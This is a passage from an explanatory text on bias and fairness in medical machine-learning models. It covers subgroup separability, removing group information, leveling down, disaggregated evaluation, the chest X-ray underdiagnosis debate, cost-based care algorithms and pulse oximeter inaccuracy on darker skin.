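The proof assumes that a scan divides into signs of disease and traces of group membership. It also assumes that ordinary training finds all the useful information and ignores everything else, as it would with unlimited data. A model trained on too little data may pick up traces of the group that do not help it, and removing them could then improve its accuracy. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets. But many medical datasets are small, and one in their own experiments has only 420 images.

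The first step also assumes faithfulness, meaning that causal effects do not cancel exactly. Silva's model violates this assumption because it ranks people within their own group, so the scores depend on group membership but cannot be used to infer it. Adversarial training rewards such cancellations.

### How clearly scans reveal the group

The effect of dataset bias on a model depends on how easily the model can identify the group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this subgroup separability. A model's prediction for a scan x is a weighted average of the predictions it would make for each group:

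p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(a | x) is the chance that a patient with this scan belongs to group a.

Suppose again that doctors missed half of the cases in group 1, but that the groups are the same size. If the model can identify a patient's group with certainty from the scan, it predicts a risk of 33% for patients with a shadow in group 1 and 67% for those in the other group. If the scan contains no information about the group, the model weights these two predictions equally and gives everyone with a shadow a risk of 50%. If the scan indicates a 90% chance that the patient is in group 1, the prediction is 0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × 33%, or about 37%.

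With high separability, all the error falls on the underdiagnosed group, and a fairness metric calculated from correct labels will reveal it. With low separability, the groups share the error and their true positive rates fall together, so a metric that compares those rates may show nothing wrong. How far the rates fall depends on the size of the underdiagnosed group and the share of its cases that doctors missed. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the patients, the model would give everyone with a shadow a risk of 63%, close to the correct 67%.

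Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to predict the group from the image for eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
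|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

These figures show what one type of network could learn from each dataset. PAPILA has 420 images, so its low score for sex may partly reflect a lack of data.

The researchers then randomly relabeled 25% of the ill patients in group 1 as healthy. Depending on the attribute, group 1 was women, people aged 60 or over, non-White patients or people with darker skin. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all twenty against the original labels. In the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, group 1 lost more accuracy as separability increased, while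 group 0 was mostly unaffected, except for sex in MIMIC, where group 0 also did significantly worse. The researchers think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with less data for each.

All five combinations below 0.9 involve skin or retinal images, and all six above 0.9 involve chest X-rays, which also come from much larger datasets. The experiment therefore cannot fully distinguish the effect of separability from the effects of image type and dataset size.

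A further test supports the assumption that ordinary training uses group information only when it helps. Jones and colleagues froze each model's features and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Models trained on the altered labels had more group information in their features when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two.

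### When the bias disappears at test time

Hiding group membership could still help if the training data contain a bias that the test data do not. Earlier evidence was contradictory. Some methods had worked on simple images of colored digits, but such methods failed on a more complex benchmark of small photographs.

Jones and colleagues tested the idea on the same eleven combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased and created a biased version for each mechanism by altering half of the ill patients in group 1. They blurred these patients' images for a presentation disparity, dropped the patients for a prevalence disparity, and labeled them healthy for an annotation disparity. They then compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and a conditional one, running each method five times on the original data and on each biased version, for a total of 660 training runs.

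When the researchers trained and tested on the original data, removing group information at best matched ordinary training. It did the most damage where separability was lowest, meaning the group was hardest to detect. The researchers suggest that in these cases the group's traces may be entangled with the signs of disease, so that removing one damages the other. This damage does not follow from the proof, under which removal can be harmless on unbiased data.

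The results of training on biased data and testing on the original data depended on the mechanism of bias. Removal worked best against presentation disparities. In datasets with high separability, it made the model more accurate for group 1 than ordinary training, without reducing accuracy for group 0. It did little against the other two disparities. Across all three, removal performed better as separability increased, and where separability was low, it made the model substantially less accurate for both groups. The conditional method followed the same pattern.

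Hiding the group may have worked against presentation disparities partly because of how the researchers created them. Only ill patients in group 1 had blurred images, so the blur revealed both the group and the disease. Training a model to hide the group therefore discourages it from using the blur, which was absent from the test images. If a hospital's scanner blurred the signs of disease in group 1, new patients' scans would be blurred too, and hiding the group would not make the signs clearer.

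Prevalence disparities create a different problem, because a model that hides the group completely has to discard some of the evidence of disease. In the running example, when many of group 1's ill patients are missing from the records, 24% of group 0 and 17% of group 1 have a shadow, so the shadow is also a clue to the group. Jones and colleagues note that in 2019 Zhao and Gordon related the resulting loss of accuracy to the difference between the groups' base rates.

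Developers can rarely run such a test on real bias, because it requires training on biased data and testing on unbiased data. If they had unbiased data, they could train on that instead.

### What earlier benchmarks found

Before the proof, several large comparisons had found little benefit from mitigation methods. Most of these comparisons tested models on held-out data from the same source as the training data, where the proof shows that removing useful group information can only make predictions worse.

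Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, studied hospital and insurance records. They penalized differences between the groups' predictions without changing the features, so the study is only indirect evidence about removing group membership. Across 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and sensitive attribute, stronger penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity almost always made predictions worse for every group. Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. In one case, the AUC for predicting whether Black patients would return to the hospital within 30 days rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

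Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* that no method did better for the worst-off group than ordinary training with the groups balanced in size. Adversarial training and two related penalties could achieve equalized odds, but only at settings that made the model much worse for every group. A program extracted the labels from radiology reports. On one of the two datasets, its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and positive predictive value, was only 54.3% for "No Finding" when compared with radiologists' labels. The benchmark therefore partly measured how well each model reproduced the program's mistakes.

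Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) made the broadest of these comparisons in *MEDFAIR*, training more than 7,000 models with eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets. The algorithms included three adversarial methods and two disentanglement methods. None was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or a different one. Data from a different source may have their own biases, so this does not show how the methods would perform on unbiased data. Zong and colleagues suggest that each method may succeed against the bias it targets but fail when a dataset contains several.

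### The current evidence

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more careful tuning in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They searched for the best settings for each method on each of seven image datasets and found that many mitigation methods do not reliably outperform well-tuned ordinary training. Two of the datasets are medical, with age as the sensitive attribute in HAM10000 and skin type in Fitzpatrick17k. The next table gives results for ordinary training, an adversarial method called LAFTR, and RandAugment, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images and ignores group membership. AUC is in percent here.

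| Method | HAM10000: AUC | Worst group | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 84.7 | 4.1 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 2.9 |
| LAFTR | 86.7 | 81.7 | 6.2 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 2.9 |
| RandAugment | 89.1 | 84.7 | 5.0 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 2.5 |

LAFTR did worse than ordinary training on HAM10000 and better on Fitzpatrick17k. Across all seven datasets, it improved results for both groups on three and worsened them for both on one. On the other three, it helped the better-off group and harmed the worse-off group. The improvements do not contradict the proof, which assumes unlimited data. Fitzpatrick17k has only about 17,000 images, so limiting what the model can use might help it learn.

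Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation before specialized fairness methods. RandAugment matched or improved the results of both groups on all seven datasets, but the gap between the groups widened on five of them.

The benchmark also covers large vision-language models, which answer questions about images without further training on the dataset. Larger models were usually more accurate, but not consistently fairer. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average gap between groups was 2.9 percentage points for the smallest version, 7.7 for the middle one and 3.4 for the largest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The results cover only images of faces, people and birds, because the models did not produce probabilities suitable for calculating AUC on the medical images.

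Some recent work is more favorable to removal. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) tested a disentanglement method on 34,809 CheXpert images, with patients divided into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity. They report less demographic bias and better fairness across these groups. Chest X-rays have high separability, the condition in which removal worked best in the earlier experiments. The study also introduces a metric for how much demographic structure the method removes from the features, but a good score does not show that removal was harmless.

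### Leveling down

A method can close the gap between groups by making the model worse for the better-off group, or for everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this leveling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate in every group.

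Leveling down happens because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires equal rates without setting how high they should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the diagnosis is uncertain, and both groups have uncertain cases. Flagging slightly more patients in the worse-off group and slightly fewer in the better-off group therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate to match the better-off group's original rate.

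Mittelstadt and his coauthors give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it finds 80 of every 100 cancers in White patients and 60 of every 100 in Black patients. Developers raise the rate for Black patients to 70 by flagging more of the uncertain cases. The hospital accepts the extra false alarms, but any further increase would cause too many. The developers can still make the rates equal by flagging fewer White patients, so that the model finds only 70 of every 100 cancers in that group too. Ten more of every 100 White patients with cancer then go without follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

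Reporting only the gap would make this last step look like an improvement from 10 points to zero. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize this because it hides the losses. They ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, and in each case they present, the methods raised the rate for one group and lowered it for the other.

Hiding group membership can lead to a worse outcome. A model that cannot identify the groups cannot make separate changes for each, so the worse-off group may not gain anything. Zietlow and colleagues also found that none of the methods they examined used held-out data to measure error rates. Deep networks make almost no errors on their training data, so the gap between groups on that data is a poor guide to the gap among new patients. According to Mittelstadt and his coauthors, these methods probably narrowed the gaps through a general decline in performance.

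As an alternative, they propose minimum rates. For example, a hospital could require the model to find at least 75% of cancers in every group. Developers would then have no reason to lower the detection rate for White patients, but the hospital would have to accept more false alarms among Black patients or obtain better data. Another option is to judge a model by its results for the worst-off group. When Zong and colleagues used this standard to choose among models trained in the ordinary way, the worst-off group did significantly better, with no significant loss of overall performance.

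Both approaches still rely on the recorded labels, so a model can appear to reach the minimum rate while missing the same mild cases that doctors missed.

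## When do unequal results across patient groups show bias?

A hospital that requires a model to meet a minimum detection rate in every group may find that the model falls far below it in one group. The model may be worse at recognizing disease in that group, but a model that treats all groups alike can produce the same result.

Suppose a model sorts patients into two levels of risk, 10% and 60%, and flags those at 60%. The risks are exactly right for both group A and group B. Half of group A is at 60% risk, compared with a tenth of group B.

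| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 60% risk, flagged | 500 | 100 |
| At 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Ill and flagged | 300 | 60 |
| Ill and not flagged | 50 | 90 |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 86% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The model detects 86% of ill patients in group A but only 40% in group B, even though two patients with the same risk get the same result regardless of group. Sensitivity is low in group B because 90 of its 150 ill patients come from its large low-risk majority.

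To raise group B's sensitivity to 86%, the hospital would have to flag another 686 low-risk patients in group B, 617 of them healthy. Patients at the same risk in group A would remain unflagged. The false positive rates, however, would suggest bias against group A, since a healthy patient there is more than six times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

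*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which gaps to expect from a Bayes-optimal model. It assumes that the labels are correct, the data represent the patients the model will serve, and fairness calls for accurate predictions in every group. Under these conditions, neither more data nor a better model would remove the gaps.

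They consider two kinds of task. When a model predicts a future outcome, the inputs X are causes of the outcome Y, as when high blood pressure leads to a stroke. In diagnosis, the disease Y causes the inputs, as when it leaves a shadow on a scan. For each kind of task, there are two simple ways in which groups can differ:

- Covariate shift (prediction): P(X) differs between the groups but P(Y | X) does not. High blood pressure is more common in one group but equally dangerous in both.
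- Outcome shift (prediction): P(X) is the same but P(Y | X) differs. Blood pressure is similar in both groups, but an unrecorded factor, such as smoking, makes strokes more likely in one of them.
- Label shift (diagnosis): P(Y) differs but P(X | Y) does not. The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- Presentation shift (diagnosis): P(Y) is the same but P(X | Y) differs. The disease is equally common but looks different.

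Label shift is a simple form of prevalence disparity, and presentation shift is a simple form of presentation disparity. The example with two risk levels is covariate shift if the recorded inputs fully determine each patient's risk.

The next table shows what an optimal model guarantees in each case, depending on whether group membership is one of its inputs.

| | Calibrated in each group, without group | Calibrated in each group, with group | Equalized odds, without group | Equalized odds, with group |
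|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

An optimal model that takes group membership as an input is always calibrated, because its score is the actual risk among patients with the same inputs in the same group. If the model doesn't have group membership, its score is the average risk among patients with the same inputs across both groups. That average is guaranteed to match each group's risk only under covariate shift, where the same inputs imply the same risk in both groups.

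Under label shift, ill patients look the same in both groups, and so do healthy ones. A model that uses only the scan therefore satisfies equalized odds, even if it is a bad model, because the distribution of scores is the same in both groups for ill patients and for healthy ones. In the running example, flagging everyone with a shadow satisfies equalized odds. But if the model also uses the group, it estimates a risk of 67% for a shadow in group 0 and 47% in group 1. With a threshold of 50%, the true positive rate becomes 80% in group 0 and 0% in group 1.

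Even when equalized odds holds, other metrics can differ between groups, as positive predictive value does in the running example. Equal results on every metric are guaranteed only if scores and labels have the same joint distribution in both groups. An optimal model does not guarantee this under any of the four shifts, though a single metric may still match by coincidence.

Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs offers little assurance for chest X-rays. The scans reveal the group so clearly that, even among patients with the same diagnosis, they differ between groups, so the guarantee under label shift does not apply. The model can behave almost as if group membership were one of its inputs.

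### Comparing similar patients

If groups naturally differ in their mix of patients, a fairer comparison would adjust for the mix. Pfohl and colleagues do this by weighting. To examine group B, they choose a control variable V, which can be the inputs, the label or the score. They then weight every patient in the whole population by P(group B | V), the chance that a patient with that value of V belongs to group B. The weighted population has the same distribution of V as group B. The test statistic is

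T = (metric in group B) − (metric in the weighted population).

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each and V is the score. Of the 1,400 patients at 10% risk, 900 belong to group B, so each of the 1,400 gets a weight of 900/1,400, or 0.64. Each of the 600 patients at 60% risk gets a weight of 100/600, or 0.17. The weighted population then has 90 ill patients at 10% risk and 60 at 60% risk, so its sensitivity is 60/150, or 40%, the same as group B's. T is therefore zero, and the mix of scores explains the whole gap.

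If the model instead underestimates risk in group B, so that 20% of the unflagged patients there are ill, sensitivity in group B falls to 60/240, or 25%, compared with 29% in the weighted population. This gap of 4 percentage points shows that the same score corresponds to different actual risks in the two groups. The gap understates the problem because the weighted population includes group B. Compared with group A alone, weighted in the same way, the gap would be 15 points.

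Which control variable can explain a gap depends on the cause:

- Controlling for the inputs explains gaps under covariate shift.
- Controlling for the label explains them under label shift, provided the model does not use group membership.
- Controlling for the score explains them in all four settings, provided the model is optimal and uses group membership.

Comparing patient groups after controlling for the model's inputs can provide evidence about the cause of a gap as well as about the model. If the model does not use group membership and a gap remains, the same inputs must imply different risks in different groups. If the gap disappears, the result is harder to interpret when scans reveal the group, because controlling for the inputs then removes the gap whatever its cause.

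Weighting can be unreliable when a few patients get very large weights. This happens with methods that divide by a patient's probability of belonging to a group, which may be tiny. Pfohl and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting by the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

### Simulated data and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, using 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. To simulate label shift, they had the condition affect half of one group and a tenth of the other, while a single measurement had the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. The results generally agreed with the theory. Models that used group membership were calibrated in every setting. Controlling for the label explained the gaps only under label shift, and only in models that did not use group membership.

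Adding group membership improved the predicted risks in every setting except covariate shift and an extra one where the inputs already revealed the group. Sensitivity often rose while specificity (the share of healthy people the model leaves unflagged) fell, or the reverse, but net benefit, which combines the two, improved. A developer who looked only at sensitivity might conclude that a better model had become worse for one group.

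They also studied two prediction tasks with Californian census data from 2013 to 2018, dividing people into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people. The other task was to predict who had public health insurance among people aged 65 or younger with incomes below $30,000. The share with this insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

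Adding group membership improved income predictions only slightly, and differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance, a pattern that resembles covariate shift. Adding it improved insurance predictions for nearly every group, and the inputs generally did not explain the gaps in performance. People with similar records but different backgrounds apparently had different chances of being insured, although the data do not show why.

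In the income task, when the model did not use group membership, the same score meant something different for the smallest group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people, than for other groups. Adding group membership to the model did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the single model may have fitted this group poorly because it had only 8,910 of the roughly 950,000 people in the data. Including group membership in a model therefore does not guarantee the calibration that an optimal model would have.

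### When the comparison hides a problem

A weighted comparison can miss serious faults in a poorly fitted model. Suppose a model was trained on few young patients and never learned what a certain disease looks like in young lungs. If it makes the same mistakes on every scan of young lungs, a comparison weighted to control for the inputs will compare young patients with others who have similar scans and get equally bad predictions. The gap between the groups disappears, even though better training would help these patients.

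Controlling for the score can also fail to reveal bias. In the opening example, 15% of group B is ill. Suppose a model ignores differences in risk within group B and gives everyone there a score of 15%, but still gives patients in group A scores of 10% or 60%. Its scores are calibrated, and the weighted comparison shows no problem. But the model flags nobody in group B, including the 100 patients whose risk is 60%.

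Selection causes a different problem, because the records no longer represent the patients the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a dataset that included 80% of people with the condition and 40% of those without it. This doubles the odds of the condition in the data, so an actual risk of 20% looks like 33%. An optimal model that uses group membership is therefore miscalibrated, but because the error is the same in both groups, a given score still corresponds to the same actual risk in each.

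In another simulation, the dataset included 80% of the people without the condition in both groups, but 50% of those with it in one group and only 25% in the other. An actual risk of 50% therefore appears in the data as 38% in one group and 24% in the other. A model that fits these records perfectly would pass a weighted comparison on held-out records, because those records are distorted in the same way. The missing-patients world discussed earlier has the same structure. If selection instead depends only on the inputs or the group, an optimal model that uses both remains correct in the full population.

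The comparison also cannot detect wrong labels, because it relies on them. Pfohl and colleagues recommend making weighted comparisons alongside ordinary ones and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose the control variables.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued over how to interpret such gaps in a prominent study of chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of neural network on each of three public datasets and on a combined set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They split each dataset at random into training, validation and test sets, and used a single decision threshold for all patients.

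They focused on "no finding", the label for images that show none of the listed diseases. A false positive here is a missed diagnosis, so they called the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. In MIMIC, the only dataset for which they had race and insurance data, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women.

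The pattern differed in the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits patients for research on particular illnesses, and only 37 test images from patients over 80 were labeled "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They interpreted this as selective underdiagnosis, since more random errors in those groups should have increased false alarms as well.

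That pattern rules out purely random errors, but it doesn't establish bias. In the opening example, a perfectly calibrated model with one threshold produces the same inverse relationship. It misses 60% of ill patients in group B and 14% in group A, but gives false alarms for 5% of healthy patients in group B and 31% in group A.

The study also examined predictive parity. Among patients the model declared healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in prevalence, since far fewer young patients in the data were ill.

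*Nature Medicine* published the study and, in 2022, two comments criticizing it. In one, Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data. Because the groups differed in age and in how often they had each disease, a single threshold would produce unequal error rates even if the same image implied the same disease in every group.

Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out a problem with the random split. We can interpret the gaps as underdiagnosis only if the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too. The model could not then have learned underdiagnosis from them. This is a strong objection to the claim that the model learned its bias from doctors' mistakes. It doesn't rule out other faults, such as poor performance on groups with few training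 images, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair.

Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote the other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments in the same journal that year.

Their original paper had already addressed some of these issues. It acknowledged that prevalence differed between groups and that the labels might contain doctors' biases. But it maintained that equal underdiagnosis rates were still desirable, because an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy may lose care whatever the reason for the error. It also argued against setting a separate threshold for each group, because small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes considered,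 and people's descriptions of their own race can vary.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about values. Someone can accept every statistical point in the opening example and still object to the 40% because they want equal underdiagnosis rates even when risks differ. Equalizing the rates would cause several hundred more false alarms in group B, or more missed patients in group A.

### What later work has settled

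Later tests suggest that differences between the patients explain most of the racial gap in "no finding", but not the gap for every disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC. They set one threshold for everyone, aiming for an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test sets to include equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients, with similar ages and disease prevalence across the groups.

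| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but declared healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| After resampling | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill but declared healthy, MIMIC | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| After resampling | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion missed, CheXpert | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| After resampling | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion missed, MIMIC | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| After resampling | 15% | 18% | 20% |

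For "no finding", the gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 8 points to 2 in MIMIC. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the model still missed more cases in Black patients. Age and prevalence do not explain this gap. It could come from the model, the labels or some other difference between the patients, such as how much fluid they had.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset. The rate for Black patients was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. They concluded that the makeup of the test sets was a more likely cause of the gaps than bias in the model. However, the same kind of program labeled both datasets, so labeling errors could also produce similar gaps in both.

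Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. In MIMIC, 38% of images from Black patients are labeled "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients. If part of that difference comes from missed diagnoses, resampling to match the groups' recorded prevalence leaves those errors in the data.

Evidence about the labels is limited. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that disagreement over CheXpert labels was generally low and similar across groups, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps. But low disagreement does not rule out systematic underdiagnosis, because radiologists can agree and all miss the same cases.

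The age gap remains harder to explain. Glocker and colleagues matched racial groups by age, but that does not show whether a model treats young patients fairly. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found worse results for patients under 40 and over 65, even on the balanced error rate. This rate averages the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not depend directly on prevalence. Prevalence alone is therefore a less likely explanation, but the mix of easy and difficult cases can still affect the balanced error rate. In the opening example, the balanced error rate is 23% in group A and 32% in group B.

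A comparison with doctors avoids some of these problems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on images and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images with reference labels from radiologists, it detected three conditions about as well as or better than three other radiologists. But the share of cases missed differed more between patient groups for the model than for the radiologists.

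The model and the radiologists judged the same images, so a difference in prevalence alone cannot explain why the model's gaps were larger. This comparison is better evidence of a fault in the model than a raw gap, but it is not conclusive. The 666 images include few ill patients from some groups, and gaps also depend on how readily the model or a radiologist diagnoses disease. Radiologists also supplied the reference labels, so any mistakes they shared with the radiologists being tested would be scored as correct.

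Researchers still use the raw underdiagnosis gap to measure fairness. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) compares groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity. Training first on synthetic images reduced the difference between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates from 26 to 21 points in MIMIC and from 12 to 10 in CheXpert. Average performance also improved, so the gap did not shrink because of a general decline in accuracy. But the remaining 21-point gap in MIMIC could include the effects of age and prevalence as well as any bias in the model.

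## What do cases from medicine show?

The dispute over chest X-rays is hard to settle because researchers have few independent measurements to check the labels against. In other areas of medicine, they have compared scores with laboratory results, later deaths or cancer registries, and have sometimes traced a bias to its source. The remedies they have tried include a new label, a better sensor, and equations that include or omit race.

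### Health care costs as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care management programs that offer extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Many choose these patients with commercial software that predicts health care costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm calculates a score from insurance claims and does not use race. The hospital automatically selects patients who score above the 97th percentile for the program and asks doctors to consider those above the 55th.

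Whether the scores looked fair depended on the outcome used to check them:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's costs, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores are well calibrated for cost but not for health. Clinical measurements confirm that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

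The cause is an annotation disparity, in which patients with the same need have different labels. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to lower trust in the health system.

To measure how this affected selection for the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

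They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The next table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

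Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

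The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost as the label, since one aim of these programs is to save money. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, has weaknesses too. It includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed, so patients who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. Using it also means assuming that the sickest patients benefit most from the program.

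*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool, AEquity, that identified the least biased of these three labels from a sample of only 1,024 patients. But the tool compares labels that are already available, so someone still has to think of a better label and collect it.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the tissue absorbs. Melanin absorbs some of the light too, which can make the reading less accurate on darker skin. This is a presentation disparity, because the same oxygen level produces different readings. The distortion is in the input, unlike in the cost case.

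*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) tested five fingertip devices from a home monitoring program for COVID-19 patients in England. At the same true oxygen level, all five gave higher readings for a patient with a typical dark skin tone than for one with a typical light skin tone. The average difference was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, but it led to substantially more missed cases of low oxygen, and fewer false alarms, among patients with darker skin.

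A small shift matters because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a nurse calls a doctor when the reading is below 92%, and a patient's true level is 91%. If readings vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the device misses this patient 25% of the time. If it also reads one point too high on average, that rises to 50%.

Manufacturing standards measure accuracy by the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), which can hide this problem. A device that always reads 1.6 points too high has the same root mean square error as one that always reads 1.6 points too low, but only the first can make low oxygen look normal. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a sensor that American regulators cleared in July 2026.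 That figure alone does not show how often the sensor misses low oxygen in each group.

A distorted input can also distort labels. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance toward the severity of sleep apnea only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two groups of research volunteers. The share of disturbances that met a 4% criterion for this drop was 21% lower among Black than White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. If 15 of a White patient's 30 disturbances per hour counted, about 12 would count for a Black patient with the same breathing. A model trained on these severity scores would learn the difference as if it were a real difference in severity.

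Scoring based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. In both groups, it was also associated with cardiovascular events or death among Black participants, while oxygen-based scores had no significant association. These results suggest that oxygen-based scoring misses important disturbances, but they don't prove that skin pigment is the cause. An oximeter that always reads one point too high still measures the size of a drop correctly, so pigment could explain the result only if the error grows as oxygen falls. If it doesn't, oxygen levels may actually fall less in Black participants during a disturbance.

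Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, rejects compensating with a different threshold for Black patients and calls for measurements that are accurate for everyone. Skin tone varies widely among people of the same race, so a threshold based on race would overcorrect for some patients and undercorrect for others. It also would not reduce the random variation in the readings.

Regulation has moved slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021. In January 2025, it proposed new recommendations for testing the devices, citing concerns about skin pigmentation (Federal Register, 2025). According to MedTech Dive, the agency also asked makers of already cleared oximeters to test them for unequal performance and submit the results. The recommendations would replace guidance from 2013 but are not binding. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance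 on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing them was only a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

### Race in lung function equations

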